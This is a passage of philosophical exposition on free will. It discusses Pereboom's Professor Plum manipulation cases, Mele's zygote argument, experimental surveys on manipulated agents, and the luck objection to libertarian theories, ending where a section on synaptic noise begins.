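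Frankfurt's case has therefore done more to shift attention to the origin of decisions than to settle the argument about alternatives. Some incompatibilists accept that Jones is responsible even though he has no alternatives, but still think determinism would make responsibility impossible, because nobody in a determined world would be the ultimate origin of a decision. The story doesn't answer them, because Jones acts for his own reasons but Frankfurt leaves open where those reasons came from.

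## Professor Plum: decisions caused by manipulation and by ordinary causes

Frankfurt left open where Jones's reasons came from. Derk Pereboom describes four possible origins for a person's reasons and argues that the person deserves no blame for acting on them in any of the four cases. His example is Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for his own advantage. The argument supports the claim that determinism rules out basic desert, which is half of hard incompatibilism. Pereboom uses a different argument, the disappearing-agent objection, for undetermined decisions.

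Pereboom doesn't rely on the consequence argument, because he agrees with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having had a relevant alternative. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes the case he uses to defend Frankfurt, which is designed to escape the dilemma about Black's sign. Joe is considering whether to cheat on his taxes. He could decide against it only if he first paid closer attention to his moral reasons, which he is free to do, though he might still cheat afterwards. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will make him decide to cheat if he pays that much attention. He never does, and he decides to cheat on his own. Nothing determined this decision, since he could have started paying attention at any moment. Doing so would have triggered the device and spared him the blame, but Joe had no idea of that,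 so Pereboom thinks this alternative can't explain why we blame him.

### The conditions Plum meets

Pereboom designed Plum to meet several well-known compatibilist accounts of which causes leave a decision free.

Plum wants to kill White and wants that desire to move him, which is what Frankfurt requires. In this respect he resembles an addict who is glad that her craving moves her. Frankfurt thinks she can be responsible for taking the drug even if she couldn't have resisted it, and Plum's desire isn't even irresistible.

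Plum's deliberation also responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require. If he had expected worse consequences for himself, he would have decided not to kill White. Fischer and Ravizza add that the process that produces a decision, which they call a "mechanism", must be the person's own. On their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. They come to see that their choices affect the world and accept that others can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Philosophers disagree about whether Plum meets this requirement in every case.

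Plum also acts in character, because he is often selfish. He understands moral reasons and usually acts on them when his selfish reasons are weak.

### From the neuroscientists to the ordinary world

In Pereboom's original first case, neuroscientists use radio-like equipment to control Plum from moment to moment. Critics doubted that such a person would be making decisions. Demetriou argues in *The Soft-line Solution* that the description has more than one reading and that the argument fails. In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts thinking about White. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know it will certainly lead him to decide to kill her. If they had not pressed it, he would have let her live.

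Next, Pereboom imagines that the neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life and then left him alone. The programme often makes him selfish, and it guarantees that he will decide to kill White in the circumstances he now faces.

In the third case, Plum is selfish in the same way, but the cause is strict training in the community where he grew up instead of neuroscientists. The training ended before he was able to resist or change it. In the last case, he has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and his selfish reasoning and his decision follow from the distant past and the laws of nature.

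The reasoning and the brain processes behind it are the same in all four cases. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame when the neuroscientists press the button. He then challenges compatibilists to find a difference between any two neighbouring cases that would make Plum responsible in one but not the other. The programming happened decades before the murder and the button press only moments before, but Pereboom doesn't see why that should matter, or why it should matter whether neuroscientists or a community made Plum selfish. If no step makes a difference, Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary determined world either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases is that factors beyond his control determine his decision.

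### Blaming Plum in every case

Michael McKenna accepts that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, but he goes through them in the opposite order. *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008) begins with the ordinary determined world. It isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility there, since the two sides disagree about that. If the cases are relevantly alike, it also isn't clear that he lacks responsibility when the neuroscientists press the button. The reply is called hard-line because it doesn't excuse Plum even when he is manipulated.

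Pereboom answers that this depends on the kind of uncertainty we begin with. Someone who has concluded that the question can't be settled will be just as uncertain about the button. But someone who is still inquiring may find one case clearer than another and use the clearer case to settle the other. Pereboom thinks the second attitude is more reasonable, because in everyday life we blame people without considering whether causes from before their birth determined what they did.

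This is a fair description of how people use examples, but it makes the argument depend on how clear the example is. The button example is less clear than the one with moment-by-moment control. To show that Plum is still an agent, Pereboom points out that stubbing a toe or hearing that one's team has lost can also make someone more selfish for a while. This is true, but few people would excuse a murderer because his team had lost. Pereboom can reply that a lost match doesn't guarantee a murder, or he can start instead from the example in which Plum is programmed.

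Sofia Jeppsson defends the hard line by looking at the decision from Plum's point of view. He has to weigh his reasons and make up his mind, just as anyone else does, and nothing he can do will make the neuroscientists decide for him. Moore argues that we shouldn't give this point of view so much weight, because Plum can tell from it that he is deliberating but not where his selfishness came from.

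### Looking for a difference

Defenders of soft-line replies excuse Plum in some of the manipulation cases but not in the ordinary one. They can point out that the neuroscientists want White dead and use Plum to kill her, whereas nobody uses him that way in the ordinary case. Pereboom replies that we could replace the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by accident. If it did the same things to Plum's brain, Pereboom thinks Plum still wouldn't be responsible.

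Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, thinks that when neuroscientists intervene directly, Plum doesn't make an intentional decision at all. He compares Plum with the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that he loosens his grip. The climber's desire causes the man to fall, but he doesn't let go intentionally. In another example, by Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and produces the matching movements in his body. The person intended those movements, but the neurophysiologist decides whether they happen. Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists similarly take over part of Plum's decision, which nobody does in an ordinary determined world.

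This argument works better against the case of moment-by-moment control than against the case of the button. After the neuroscientists press the button, Plum weighs his reasons himself, and nobody produces his movements for him. Buckareff also limits his argument to direct manipulation, so it doesn't apply to the case in which Plum is programmed.

Fischer's ownership requirement suggests another difference, since selfishness produced by pressing a button may not be Plum's own. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes this, at least initially, as a soft-line reply. He answers that Plum owns his reasoning about as much after the button press as after the programming. The programmed Plum has had the same character all his life and could have come to see himself as responsible the way other people do. So Pereboom thinks Fischer would do better to take the hard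 line.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a compatibilist points out a condition that Plum doesn't meet, the incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that he does. A soft-liner therefore needs a condition that ordinary determined people can meet but manipulated people could never meet, however the story is told. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have tried to find one. They think the source of an action is whatever it depends on most reliably when circumstances vary. A manipulator who would adjust his methods to get the result he wants could be the source of Plum's act, while nothing in the distant past is so reliably connected to what an ordinary person does. This seems a real difference, but if an accidental machine had changed Plum, Deery and Nahmias would have to hold him responsible, because a machine with no goal doesn't adjust its methods.

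### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one case of design. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws. From these she works out that if she puts together a zygote, or fertilised egg, from particular atoms inside a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She does so, and thirty years later Ernie thinks carefully, judges that the act is best and performs it. He is mentally healthy, has excellent self-control and meets the compatibilist conditions. The argument runs:

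1. Ernie isn't free or responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about in a deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, his zygote didn't come about in a significantly different way from any other zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

To support the second premise, we can imagine another deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms naturally and Ernie does the same things all his life. In neither universe does he have any say over his zygote, the rest of the world or the laws of nature. Ernie had no earlier character for Diana to interfere with, so nobody can object that she replaced his real values with hers. Mele himself is undecided about the first premise.

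Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, suggests starting with a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident despite using contraception. If Ernie can be responsible for what he does thirty years later, it can't matter whether his parents wanted a child. Fischer thinks it also wouldn't matter if they had detailed wishes about his future, or even if they conceived him when they did in order to make him perform that act. But then we could replace John and Mary with Diana, and Ernie would still be responsible. So the same chain of similar cases leads to opposite conclusions depending on where we start, and Fischer thinks the argument gives us no reason to start with Diana. He calls this a stalemate and doesn't claim that it supports compatibilism.

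Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what explains Ernie's supposed lack of freedom. If it is determinism alone, the first premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If it is determinism together with Diana's plan, Ernie differs in a relevant way from people nobody designed. To test whether the plan could be enough by itself, Kearns imagines that Ernie has a small chance of being incapacitated every few seconds but otherwise does what Diana planned. He happens never to be incapacitated, so his acts follow her plan although nothing determined them. If he still isn't free, determinism can't explain why, and the second premise loses its support, because Mele defended it by comparing two deterministic universes.

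An incompatibilist can reply that we can see Ernie is unfree without knowing why. Diana's plan may just make us notice that every determined person's life follows from facts they had no say over. But this reply works only for someone who judges Ernie unfree without already being an incompatibilist.

The argument's premises also don't establish its conclusion. In *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), Mickelson, who previously published as Demetriou, points out that Ernie might be unfree because he didn't create himself, and he wouldn't have created himself under indeterministic laws of nature either. The premises would then fit Galen Strawson's view that nobody could be free in any world. Mele responded by changing his conclusion so that it no longer implies that determinism is what takes freedom away.

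### What people say about manipulated agents

Both arguments start from the judgment that a manipulated person isn't responsible, and several researchers have tested whether people share it. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, gave 480 people one of several versions of six stories. In one, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee to make him desperately want to kill someone. The businessman then deliberately knocks over a table to kill Cedric, who is sitting opposite. In the comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. The researchers combined ratings of responsibility, free will, blame and causation on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaged over the six stories, the manipulated killer scored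 3.5 and the other killer 5.7.

In later experiments, it made no significant difference whether the first person was human, acted deliberately or foresaw the effects, but the method mattered a great deal. The killer scored 5.4 when the manipulator planned the death but only changed the killer's surroundings, and 3.6 when the manipulator bypassed the killer's normal way of forming desires, as the pill does. This suggests that people mainly excuse someone whose own thinking has been interfered with, which a compatibilist can accept. But Pereboom's programmed Plum forms his desires and reasons in his usual way, so the pill case isn't a close match for his.

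Chandra Sripada tested a closer match. A scientist called Dr Z takes Bill from an orphanage as a baby and raises him to hate Mrs White and want her dead, and Bill kills her. People judged Bill less responsible than a killer whom Dr Z hadn't raised, mainly because they doubted that the killing reflected who he was deep down. When Sripada added to the story that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her, most people said that he killed her of his own free will. Cova used this fuller story in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, where 65% of 79 people agreed that Bill acted of his own free will, compared with 95% of 112 people who read about an unmanipulated Bill.

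Cova also tested a version of the zygote case with 532 people. Diane, a goddess, either creates Bill knowing with certainty what he will do, creates him knowing only what he will very likely do, or has nothing to do with his birth. At thirty, Bill deliberates and then either kills his aunt for her money or uses his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. The table shows average responsibility scores on a scale from -3 to 3, where 0 is neutral.

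| Diane's part in Bill's life | Bill kills his aunt | Bill founds a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| She created him, certain of what he would do | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| She created him, expecting it with 95% probability | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| None | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Of the people who read that Diane was certain, 88% gave Bill a score above neutral, so most didn't accept Mele's first premise. Her planning made people hold him less responsible for the murder, but the reduction was not significantly larger when she was certain, which suggests that determinism wasn't the cause. Her planning made no significant difference to how responsible they held him for the shelter. Cova expected this, because people find it easier to believe that good acts come from someone's true self.

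These results can't show what people would say if they fully understood determinism. In Cova's story, Diane can foresee Bill's act with certainty, but the story doesn't explain that the past and the laws of nature fix it. Some people may have mistakenly assumed that Bill could still have chosen otherwise, as many did with the supercomputer story. *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (Taylor and Maranges, 2020) also reports conflicting results from three experiments, in which a substantial number of people did not hold agents responsible if someone had manipulated them in the past.

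A study by Adam Feltz also provides evidence against Pereboom's claim that the accidental machine would excuse Plum as much as the neuroscientists would. Participants judged that a brain tumour reduced responsibility significantly less than a deliberate manipulator did when both caused the same behaviour. Pereboom can say that people are wrong to treat these cases differently, but he then needs an argument for this, since he can't appeal to ordinary judgment.

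The table suggests a more modest argument for incompatibilism, proposed by Patrick Todd. On his view, the incompatibilist needs to show only that manipulation makes a person *less* responsible. If manipulation and ordinary determinism don't differ in any relevant way, then determinism also makes people less responsible, and a compatibilist who holds ordinary wrongdoers fully responsible is mistaken. Many of Cova's participants would accept that manipulation reduces responsibility. But they also blamed Bill less when Diane's plan was only likely to succeed, so they may think that being part of someone else's plan is itself an excuse.

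### Which kind of authorship Plum has

The programmed Plum, the Plum with the strict upbringing and the ordinary Plum all express themselves when they decide to kill White, because the decision comes from values they have had for years and endorse. This is less clear for the Plum whose neuroscientists press the button, because although he is often selfish, he wouldn't have been selfish enough to kill her without it.

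Whether Plum has control depends on what the neuroscientists would do next. If they press the button once and leave, he could still change his mind for a good enough reason. If they stay and are ready to press it again whenever he hesitates, he can change his mind only if they let him, much as Jones could change his only if Black let him. Constant supervision therefore differs from an ordinary determined life, and a compatibilist can use this difference to excuse the supervised Plum in the first case. But no such difference separates the programmed Plum from the ordinary one, so a compatibilist who thinks control is enough for responsibility should probably blame both.

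None of the four Plums is the ultimate origin of his decision, because in each case a complete source of it lies outside him. Anyone who thinks that basic desert requires being the ultimate origin of a decision should excuse all four. But people who don't think so can reasonably say that the programmed Plum was very unlucky in his character and is still to blame for acting on it.

Pereboom accepts that control matters. Even without basic desert, we can ask Plum why he did it, and the question makes sense only because he can respond to reasons. So Pereboom can agree with Fischer about nearly all of Plum's abilities and still deny that they make him deserve to suffer.

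In Pereboom's view, removing determinism from Plum's world wouldn't help unless Plum also gained the power of agent causation. Without that power, he would have the same selfish reasons, but they would no longer guarantee his decision.

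## Alice's replayed decision: whether chance at the moment of choice takes the choice away from the agent

Besides defending the consequence argument, van Inwagen devised the best-known thought experiment against undetermined free will. Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature fixes which she will do. She tells the truth. Suppose God then a thousand times returns the universe to exactly its state before her decision and lets it run forward again.

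Across the replays, Alice would sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth. Van Inwagen expects the share of truthful outcomes to settle towards some figure, perhaps 70% or, in the simplest case, about half. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) reprints a passage in which he imagines that she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Anyone watching would come to think of the next replay as a matter of chance, like another coin toss. But the original decision doesn't differ from the replays in any way that matters. If what Alice does on the 727th occasion is a matter of chance, it seems that what she did the first time was too.

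Van Inwagen accepts that free will is a mystery. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, traces this position to three convictions: that free will is incompatible with determinism, that nobody has been able to explain how an undetermined act could be free, and that we have free will all the same. Other libertarians have tried to solve the mystery.

### The luck objection in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sets out the luck objection with a thief as its example. Applied to Alice, it goes like this:

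1. Alice told the truth, and nothing determined that she would.
2. So there is a possible world with the same laws, and exactly the same past up to the moment of her decision, in which she lies.
3. So nothing about Alice before that moment, and nothing else in the world, accounts for the difference between her telling the truth and her lying.
4. So the difference is a matter of luck.
5. So Alice isn't responsible for telling the truth.

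The first two steps only spell out what libertarians believe about free choices, so they have to resist one of the other three.

Hobart (1934) made an older form of the objection, without possible worlds, in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*. He argued that to praise a man is to describe his character with approval. We learn nothing about him from an act that doesn't come from his character, so we can't praise or blame him for it. To the extent that a choice has no cause, Hobart thought, a "freakish demon" might as well have put it into the man's mind, or his legs might as well have carried him somewhere he didn't want to go. Hobart (a pen name of Dickinson Miller) didn't claim that determinism is true. He allowed that there might be a little absolute chance in the world, but thought that any of it in our choices would make us less free.

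J. J. C. Smart gave a cruder example, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Free Will as Involving Indeterminacy and Inconceivable Without It*. He wrote that he would feel less free if a quantum event in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug. Van Inwagen named this family of objections the *Mind* argument after the journal *Mind*, where Hobart and Smart both published on free will.

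Libertarians can answer the example of the demon and the slug by pointing out that Smart had no wish to eat a slug, whereas Alice has reasons to lie and reasons to tell the truth. Many libertarians now hold that her reasons cause whichever decision she makes, though they don't guarantee it. Philosophers call these theories event-causal, because the causes are events such as Alice's noticing that a lie would save her trouble. On such a theory, her choice comes from what she cares about, so it is hers in the sense of expression.

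Derk Pereboom's disappearing-agent objection targets these theories. Suppose Alice's moral reasons for telling the truth and her selfish reasons for lying are equally strong. By the time she decides, all the events that could influence her have happened, and together they make each decision about 50% likely without settling which one she will make. According to the theory, nothing else has any influence, so nothing settles the decision. Alice therefore doesn't settle it either, and in this sense she disappears at the moment when she was supposed to be in control.

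This objection concerns what Alice does to bring about one outcome rather than the other. It seems to me sharper than the numbered one because it doesn't depend on what counts as luck or on whether someone can explain why she told the truth instead of lying.

### What the replays can and can't show

Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very long series of replays. The proportion of one choice might settle at some figure between none and all, which makes the choice look like a coin toss. Every choice might come out the same, which would make it look determined. Or the proportion might never settle, which would leave the decision with no stable odds, and that hardly looks more like control. If none of these results would reassure us, the settling proportion can't be the source of the trouble. The replays vividly illustrate step 2, that the same past can lead to different choices.

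Laura Ekstrom, a libertarian, suspects that the argument relies too heavily on the word "chance." An event is a matter of chance in one sense if its probability beforehand was less than 1, and in another if it happens without intention or purpose. Alice's telling the truth is a matter of chance in the first sense, but only the second obviously conflicts with free will.

Shabo answers with a story that doesn't rely on the word. Scientists have secretly put a device in Clara's brain that works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals she is deliberating with and makes her equally likely to accept or decline a bet. When it fails, she decides by her own undetermined deliberation, and by coincidence the odds are again even. If the device works and she accepts, it's hard to believe that this was up to her. Shabo asks libertarians what makes accepting the bet up to her when the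 device fails.

They can point out that the device cuts the connection between Clara's reasons and her choice. When the device fails, the odds are even because of how she sees the bet, and her choice expresses her in a way that a scrambled one doesn't. But Shabo is asking whether she had the power to select one option when she could equally have selected the other. Her reasons were the same either way, so they don't show that she had this power.

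### Kane's businesswoman

In Robert Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman is hurrying to a meeting that is very important to her career when she sees an assault in an alley. She thinks she ought to stop and call for help but also badly wants to get to the meeting.

Kane tries to end Strawson's regress with the undetermined "self-forming" choices that conflicts like this produce. He allows some free acts to be determined. An honest person's character may determine that she tells the truth, and she can still be ultimately responsible for it if earlier self-forming choices helped make her honest.

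In Kane's first account, the businesswoman makes an effort to resist temptation. The strength of her effort is indeterminate, much as a particle may have no exact position, so it is undetermined whether she will succeed. Kane compares her with a man who tries to shatter a glass tabletop. If the glass breaks, the man may well be responsible even if the outcome was undetermined, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do.

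This covers the case in which she stops to help, but not the one in which she goes to the meeting, since she was trying not to go. So from 1999 Kane proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one to choose each option. Whichever she chooses, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do.

Critics find it odd to try to make a particular choice, as opposed to trying to make up one's mind, and irrational to try to make two choices that exclude each other. Even if we grant Kane both efforts, the case resembles that of a vandal who throws a stone at each of two windows, when chance will make exactly one of them hit. She is plainly to blame for whichever window breaks, but it wasn't up to her which one did. Kane therefore has a good reply to step 5, because luck about which of two things someone does needn't stop her being responsible for what she does, but he hasn't shown that the agent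 settles which of the two she does.

Chance at the moment of choice also matters morally, because the businesswoman would have made the same two efforts, equally hard, had she stopped to help. If we praise her for stopping in one replay and blame her for not stopping in the next, we are responding to something other than her efforts.

Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele also object that the man who breaks the tabletop is responsible partly because he was free not to swing at it, so the businesswoman's efforts must be free too if she is to be responsible. Kane replies that the efforts are hers because her earlier free choices shaped them, and because she endorses the choice that results. But the endorsement comes too late to make the efforts hers, and the earlier choices lead back to a first one that no free choice had shaped.

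Mele treats such early choices much as Hartman answered Strawson, by starting from slight responsibility. In his example, a small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although until then there was a chance that he would. It seems too harsh to give the boy no credit at all. Mele adds that a person's past choices affect which options tempt him and how strongly, so he becomes partly responsible for the odds of his later choices.

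### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer concentrates on what he calls torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for several options, feels that none is best and decides without resolving the conflict. Most people make such decisions every day about what to eat or which film to see. His account doesn't add an effort of will to the decision.

Libertarians usually try to show that an undetermined decision *can* be non-random. In *why there are no good arguments for determinism*, Balaguer makes the stronger claim that the right kind of indeterminacy guarantees the right kind of non-randomness. By a random decision he means one that just happened to the person and that she didn't make. A torn decision is a conscious, purposeful act of choosing between tied options. If nothing outside that act influenced which option won, the person choosing is the only remaining candidate for what settled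 it. On this view, whether we have libertarian freedom is a question about the brain, namely whether any torn decisions are undetermined in this way.

Balaguer answers Pereboom more directly than Kane does. Pereboom looks for something that settles the matter before or besides the decision, and Balaguer replies that the agent settles it by deciding. Balaguer can also distinguish Clara's two situations, because the device in her brain is an outside influence.

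However, as Shabo points out, the fact that someone chose doesn't imply that it was up to her which choice she made. Everyone agrees that Alice chose in every replay, whether or not she lied. Balaguer has shown that nothing other than Alice controlled the outcome, but that is compatible with nothing at all having controlled it. His view does best if a torn decision is one's own simply because one makes it consciously, for one's own reasons, without outside interference. That may well be all we want when we choose a film.

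### Franklin's extra opportunity

In his theory, Christopher Franklin deliberately makes only one change to a good compatibilist account of control, so that the agent's reasons cause her decision without determining it.

He answers the luck objection by arguing that something about the agent does account for the difference. If the thief's desire for money raised the probability of his deciding to steal and caused the decision, we know why he stole. In the world where the thief decides not to steal, his desire to act rightly explains that decision.

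Neil Levy doubts that reasons can do this. In an example from his exchange with E. J. Lowe and Storrs McCall, Jane decides to spend her holiday in Hawaii rather than Colorado because she gives more weight to surfing than to white-water rafting. Levy asks why she weighted them that way, and argues that the only reasons available to explain the weighting are the ones being weighted. McCall and Lowe think van Inwagen went wrong earlier, by placing all the indeterminism in the single event of Alice's choosing when it belongs to the process of deliberation. But that process could still have gone the other way with the same past, so Levy's question applies at whatever point the two outcomes diverge.

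Franklin can explain why Jane went to Hawaii by saying that she wanted to surf. He has more trouble explaining why she went to Hawaii *rather than* Colorado, because she wanted to surf just as much in the replays where she goes rafting. We often accept the first kind of explanation without the second. For example, we can explain a smoker's lung cancer by his smoking, although another smoker with the same habits may stay healthy. Responsibility probably doesn't require the second kind either. If it did, we could never blame anyone for an undetermined act, however strongly he was inclined to do it.

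A different question is what Jane gains from the indeterminism. If her reasons cause her decision much as they would in a determined world, she seems to gain nothing. Franklin and Ekstrom answer that she gains the ability or opportunity to do otherwise, and that this increases her control. Kane similarly contrasts control that can be exercised in either of two ways with control that can be exercised in only one.

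Anyone who thinks determinism takes away people's alternatives should agree that indeterminism gives Jane an opportunity she would otherwise lack. But an opportunity is only as useful as one's power to decide whether to take it. On Franklin's account, that power consists in having reasons that might cause either decision, and Pereboom objects that such reasons don't settle which one she makes. So indeterminism gives Jane an open future without necessarily reducing her control, but what she does with that future still depends on chance.

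### The agent as a cause

Agent-causal theories try to supply the control that Alice seems to lack if her decision is partly a matter of chance. On these theories, Alice herself causes her decision, and her causing it doesn't consist in events inside her causing it. Because she is an enduring thing and not an event, nothing can cause *her* in the way that one event causes another, so she is literally the origin of her decision.

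Defenders of agent causation disagree about what role Alice's reasons play in her decision. Timothy O'Connor thinks only the agent causes the decision. Her desire explains it if she had the desire beforehand and the intention she forms is an intention to satisfy it. Critics find this strange, because elsewhere a factor explains an event only if it helps cause it. If a drought explains why lightning started a fire, the dryness must have helped cause the fire. Clarke developed a version in which the agent and her reasons cause the decision together, and the reasons can't cause it without her. Helen Steward stresses that agents settle matters that were open until they acted, such as whether an arm goes up, and she allows that events are causes too.

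Van Inwagen thinks appealing to agent causation doesn't help. In a later version of his story, God replays Marie's decision, and she agent-causes the crucial event in her brain in 30% of the replays but not in the others. As with Alice, nothing about the world before the decision explains the difference.

The agent-causalist can reply that the replays differ in what Alice does. Anyone who asks for an earlier fact to explain the difference is asking for a determining cause, and the agent-causalist denies that free choices have one. But the word "agent" may add little. Some philosophers now think that all causation is ultimately by things, in which case electrons are also undetermined causes of what they do. Electrons aren't free, so Alice's freedom must come from something else, probably her acting for a purpose, which event-causal theories also include.

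Pereboom argues from long-run frequencies that agent causation conflicts with physics. In his example, each action in a large class has a physical component with a probability of about 0.32, given everything else that is going on. If the laws are statistical, we should expect the component to occur about 320 times in a thousand such occasions. But an agent who is a separate cause can resist her inclinations every time. If free choices still matched the expected frequency in the long run, Pereboom thinks the match would be a "wild coincidence", because nothing would explain it. If they didn't match, the agent would be overriding the laws, and we have no evidence that this happens.

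Runyan, in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*, objects that Pereboom assumes the probability of a choice stays the same over many occasions, whatever the person does in between. Neuroscience suggests that the odds shift from one occasion to the next and depend partly on what the person has done. Runyan concludes that Pereboom's objection is empirical but lacks empirical support.

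Shifting odds don't remove the problem, though. A weather forecaster may give a different chance of rain every day, but we can still check whether it rained on about a third of the days she gave a one-in-three chance. Similarly, we could take the occasions when an action had a 0.32 chance and count how often it happened. Runyan's stronger point is that nobody has established statistical laws for people's choices, so nobody knows that there is any match to explain.

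Clarke's version avoids the coincidence because the agent causes a decision only when her reasons also cause it, with whatever probability they have. But if her contribution always matches the odds her reasons would have produced anyway, it's hard to see what difference it makes.

A few libertarians hold that free actions need no causes. Carl Ginet thinks an action caused by earlier events, even indeterministically, would depend on chance in nature. On his view, something is an action because it seems to the agent as if she is directly making it happen. David Widerker likewise stresses, in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism* (2015), that deciding to keep a promise feels like something one does, unlike a thought that pops up unbidden. As Ginet admits, someone could produce such a feeling by stimulating a person's brain when she had no wish to act, so the feeling can't be enough for control.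 Even if Alice's decision had no causes, the replays would still come out 493 to 508.

### Processes below the agent

The objections so far concern Alice's reasons and choices. Another version starts from the physical events in her brain. Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Physical processes cause the decision indeterministically.
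2. The agent has no control over those processes.
3. An agent who doesn't control the cause of something doesn't control that thing either.
4. So she doesn't control the decision, and it is a matter of luck.

Moore's argument for the second premise starts with events nobody controls, such as whether an atom in deep space decayed billions of years ago or where an electron is in an object on Earth. The particles that open a calcium channel at the end of one of Alice's nerve cells obey the same physics, and she can't detect or steer them. The next section discusses whether such events really are undetermined. Moore concludes that Balaguer, Franklin and Kane all fail to answer the objection, although one way of reading Kane looks promising.

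The third premise is a relative of van Inwagen's transfer rule, and it may prove too much. A pianist controls how loudly she plays without controlling the individual molecules in her muscles, which would be impossible if control had to begin with the smallest parts. If the premise is true, people whose brains are determined lack control too, so a compatibilist has good reason to reject it. A libertarian can reject it for the same reason and say that Alice's weighing of her reasons consists of these small-scale processes rather than merely accompanying them.

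The most developed recent defence, which takes up this idea, is Potter's (2025) *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*. Potter argues that libertarians can overcome the luck objection if they stop picturing the brain as a deterministic machine occasionally disturbed by random events. There is little evidence that a single random event, such as the movement of one ion, can change a mammal's decision. Potter holds that the brain's physical state is always slightly indefinite, so the way the brain is organised, including what the person wants, can help determine what happens next. A person exercises control both over time, by developing the reasons that guide her, and at the moment of decision. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025), who co-wrote some of this work with Potter, describes people as adjusting their own decision procedure while they use it, because no ready-made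 procedure could cover every new situation.

*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary from October 2025, accepts much of this as a description of how living things control what they do. It objects that the control comes from *constraining* low-level randomness, so the randomness itself doesn't make a choice any more the agent's own. A choice is mine if it can be traced to who I am and what I want, and the more fully it can be traced, the smaller the role of chance.

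The commentary seems right about that. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees whether the draughts are random or determined, so its control doesn't come from the openness of the weather. Potter and Mitchell have a good answer to the charge that chance destroys control, since creatures that evolved in a noisy world had to become good at managing noise. But they haven't shown that the noise gives anyone a kind of authorship that a determined creature would lack. Only someone who already thinks determinism closes off our alternatives will see the openness itself as a gain.

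### When the unlikely option wins

Most of these examples involve ties, where chance looks harmless because neither outcome would be a mistake. A case where the agent's reasons favor one option is a harder test. Suppose Nora's reasons make her 90% likely to accept job B and 10% likely to accept job A. In a thousand replays, she would accept B about 900 times, but in the actual decision she accepts A.

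| Theory | What makes accepting A Nora's own |
|---|---|
| Hobart | Nothing, in so far as her character didn't produce it |
| Kane | She was also trying to choose A, and succeeded, provided that she was really torn |
| Balaguer | His argument covers only ties; extended to this case, her conscious choosing settled it |
| Franklin | Her reasons for A caused it, and she had the opportunity to choose B |
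| O'Connor, Clarke and Steward | She herself caused it, although she was inclined the other way |
| Ginet | She did it, and she meant it to satisfy her wish for what A offered |
| Pereboom | It may express her, but unless she is an agent-cause, nothing about her settled it |

Nora's choice differs from eating a slug because she liked the pay at A, and that moved her to accept it. On most of these theories, then, the choice expresses something about her, though not what she cared about most. If she had judged B to be better, accepting A looks like weakness of will, and people usually think of such weakness as their own.

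She also has a good deal of control. If A had offered half the salary, her chance of accepting it might have dropped from one in ten to one in a thousand, and if it had offered twice as much, she would probably have accepted it. Her reasons determine the odds but not whether she chooses A on this occasion, and only agent-causal theorists claim that she has any further control. On Mele's view, if she had spent years letting money sway her, she might be partly responsible for the one-in-ten chance of choosing A, much as a careless driver is responsible for being at risk of a crash.

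Nora probably should not be glad of that chance. If a pill would make her choose whatever she judged better, she might sensibly take it before five o'clock. She would lose only the opportunity to choose against her own judgment, which she had no reason to want on this occasion. The pill would do nothing when two options were tied, which may be why Kane and Balaguer look for freedom in such cases. A libertarian can still insist that Nora deserves credit for choosing B only if she could have chosen A, but then that possibility matters for what she deserves and not for how well she decides.

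McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face this problem as well as libertarians, and that responsiveness to reasons, which compatibilists usually appeal to, isn't enough to answer it. If our brains are in fact indeterministic, a compatibilist who holds people responsible also has to say whether Nora is responsible for the one time in ten. The other nine are easier for compatibilists, because they don't think the tenth had to be possible for those choices to be hers.

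## A synapse that may or may not release: whether noise in the brain is real chance

Van Inwagen stipulated that nothing settled Alice's decision in advance. Whether any event in a real brain is undetermined in this way is a question for neuroscience and physics. A good place to look is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, where signals often fail to get across.

### One impulse at a synapse

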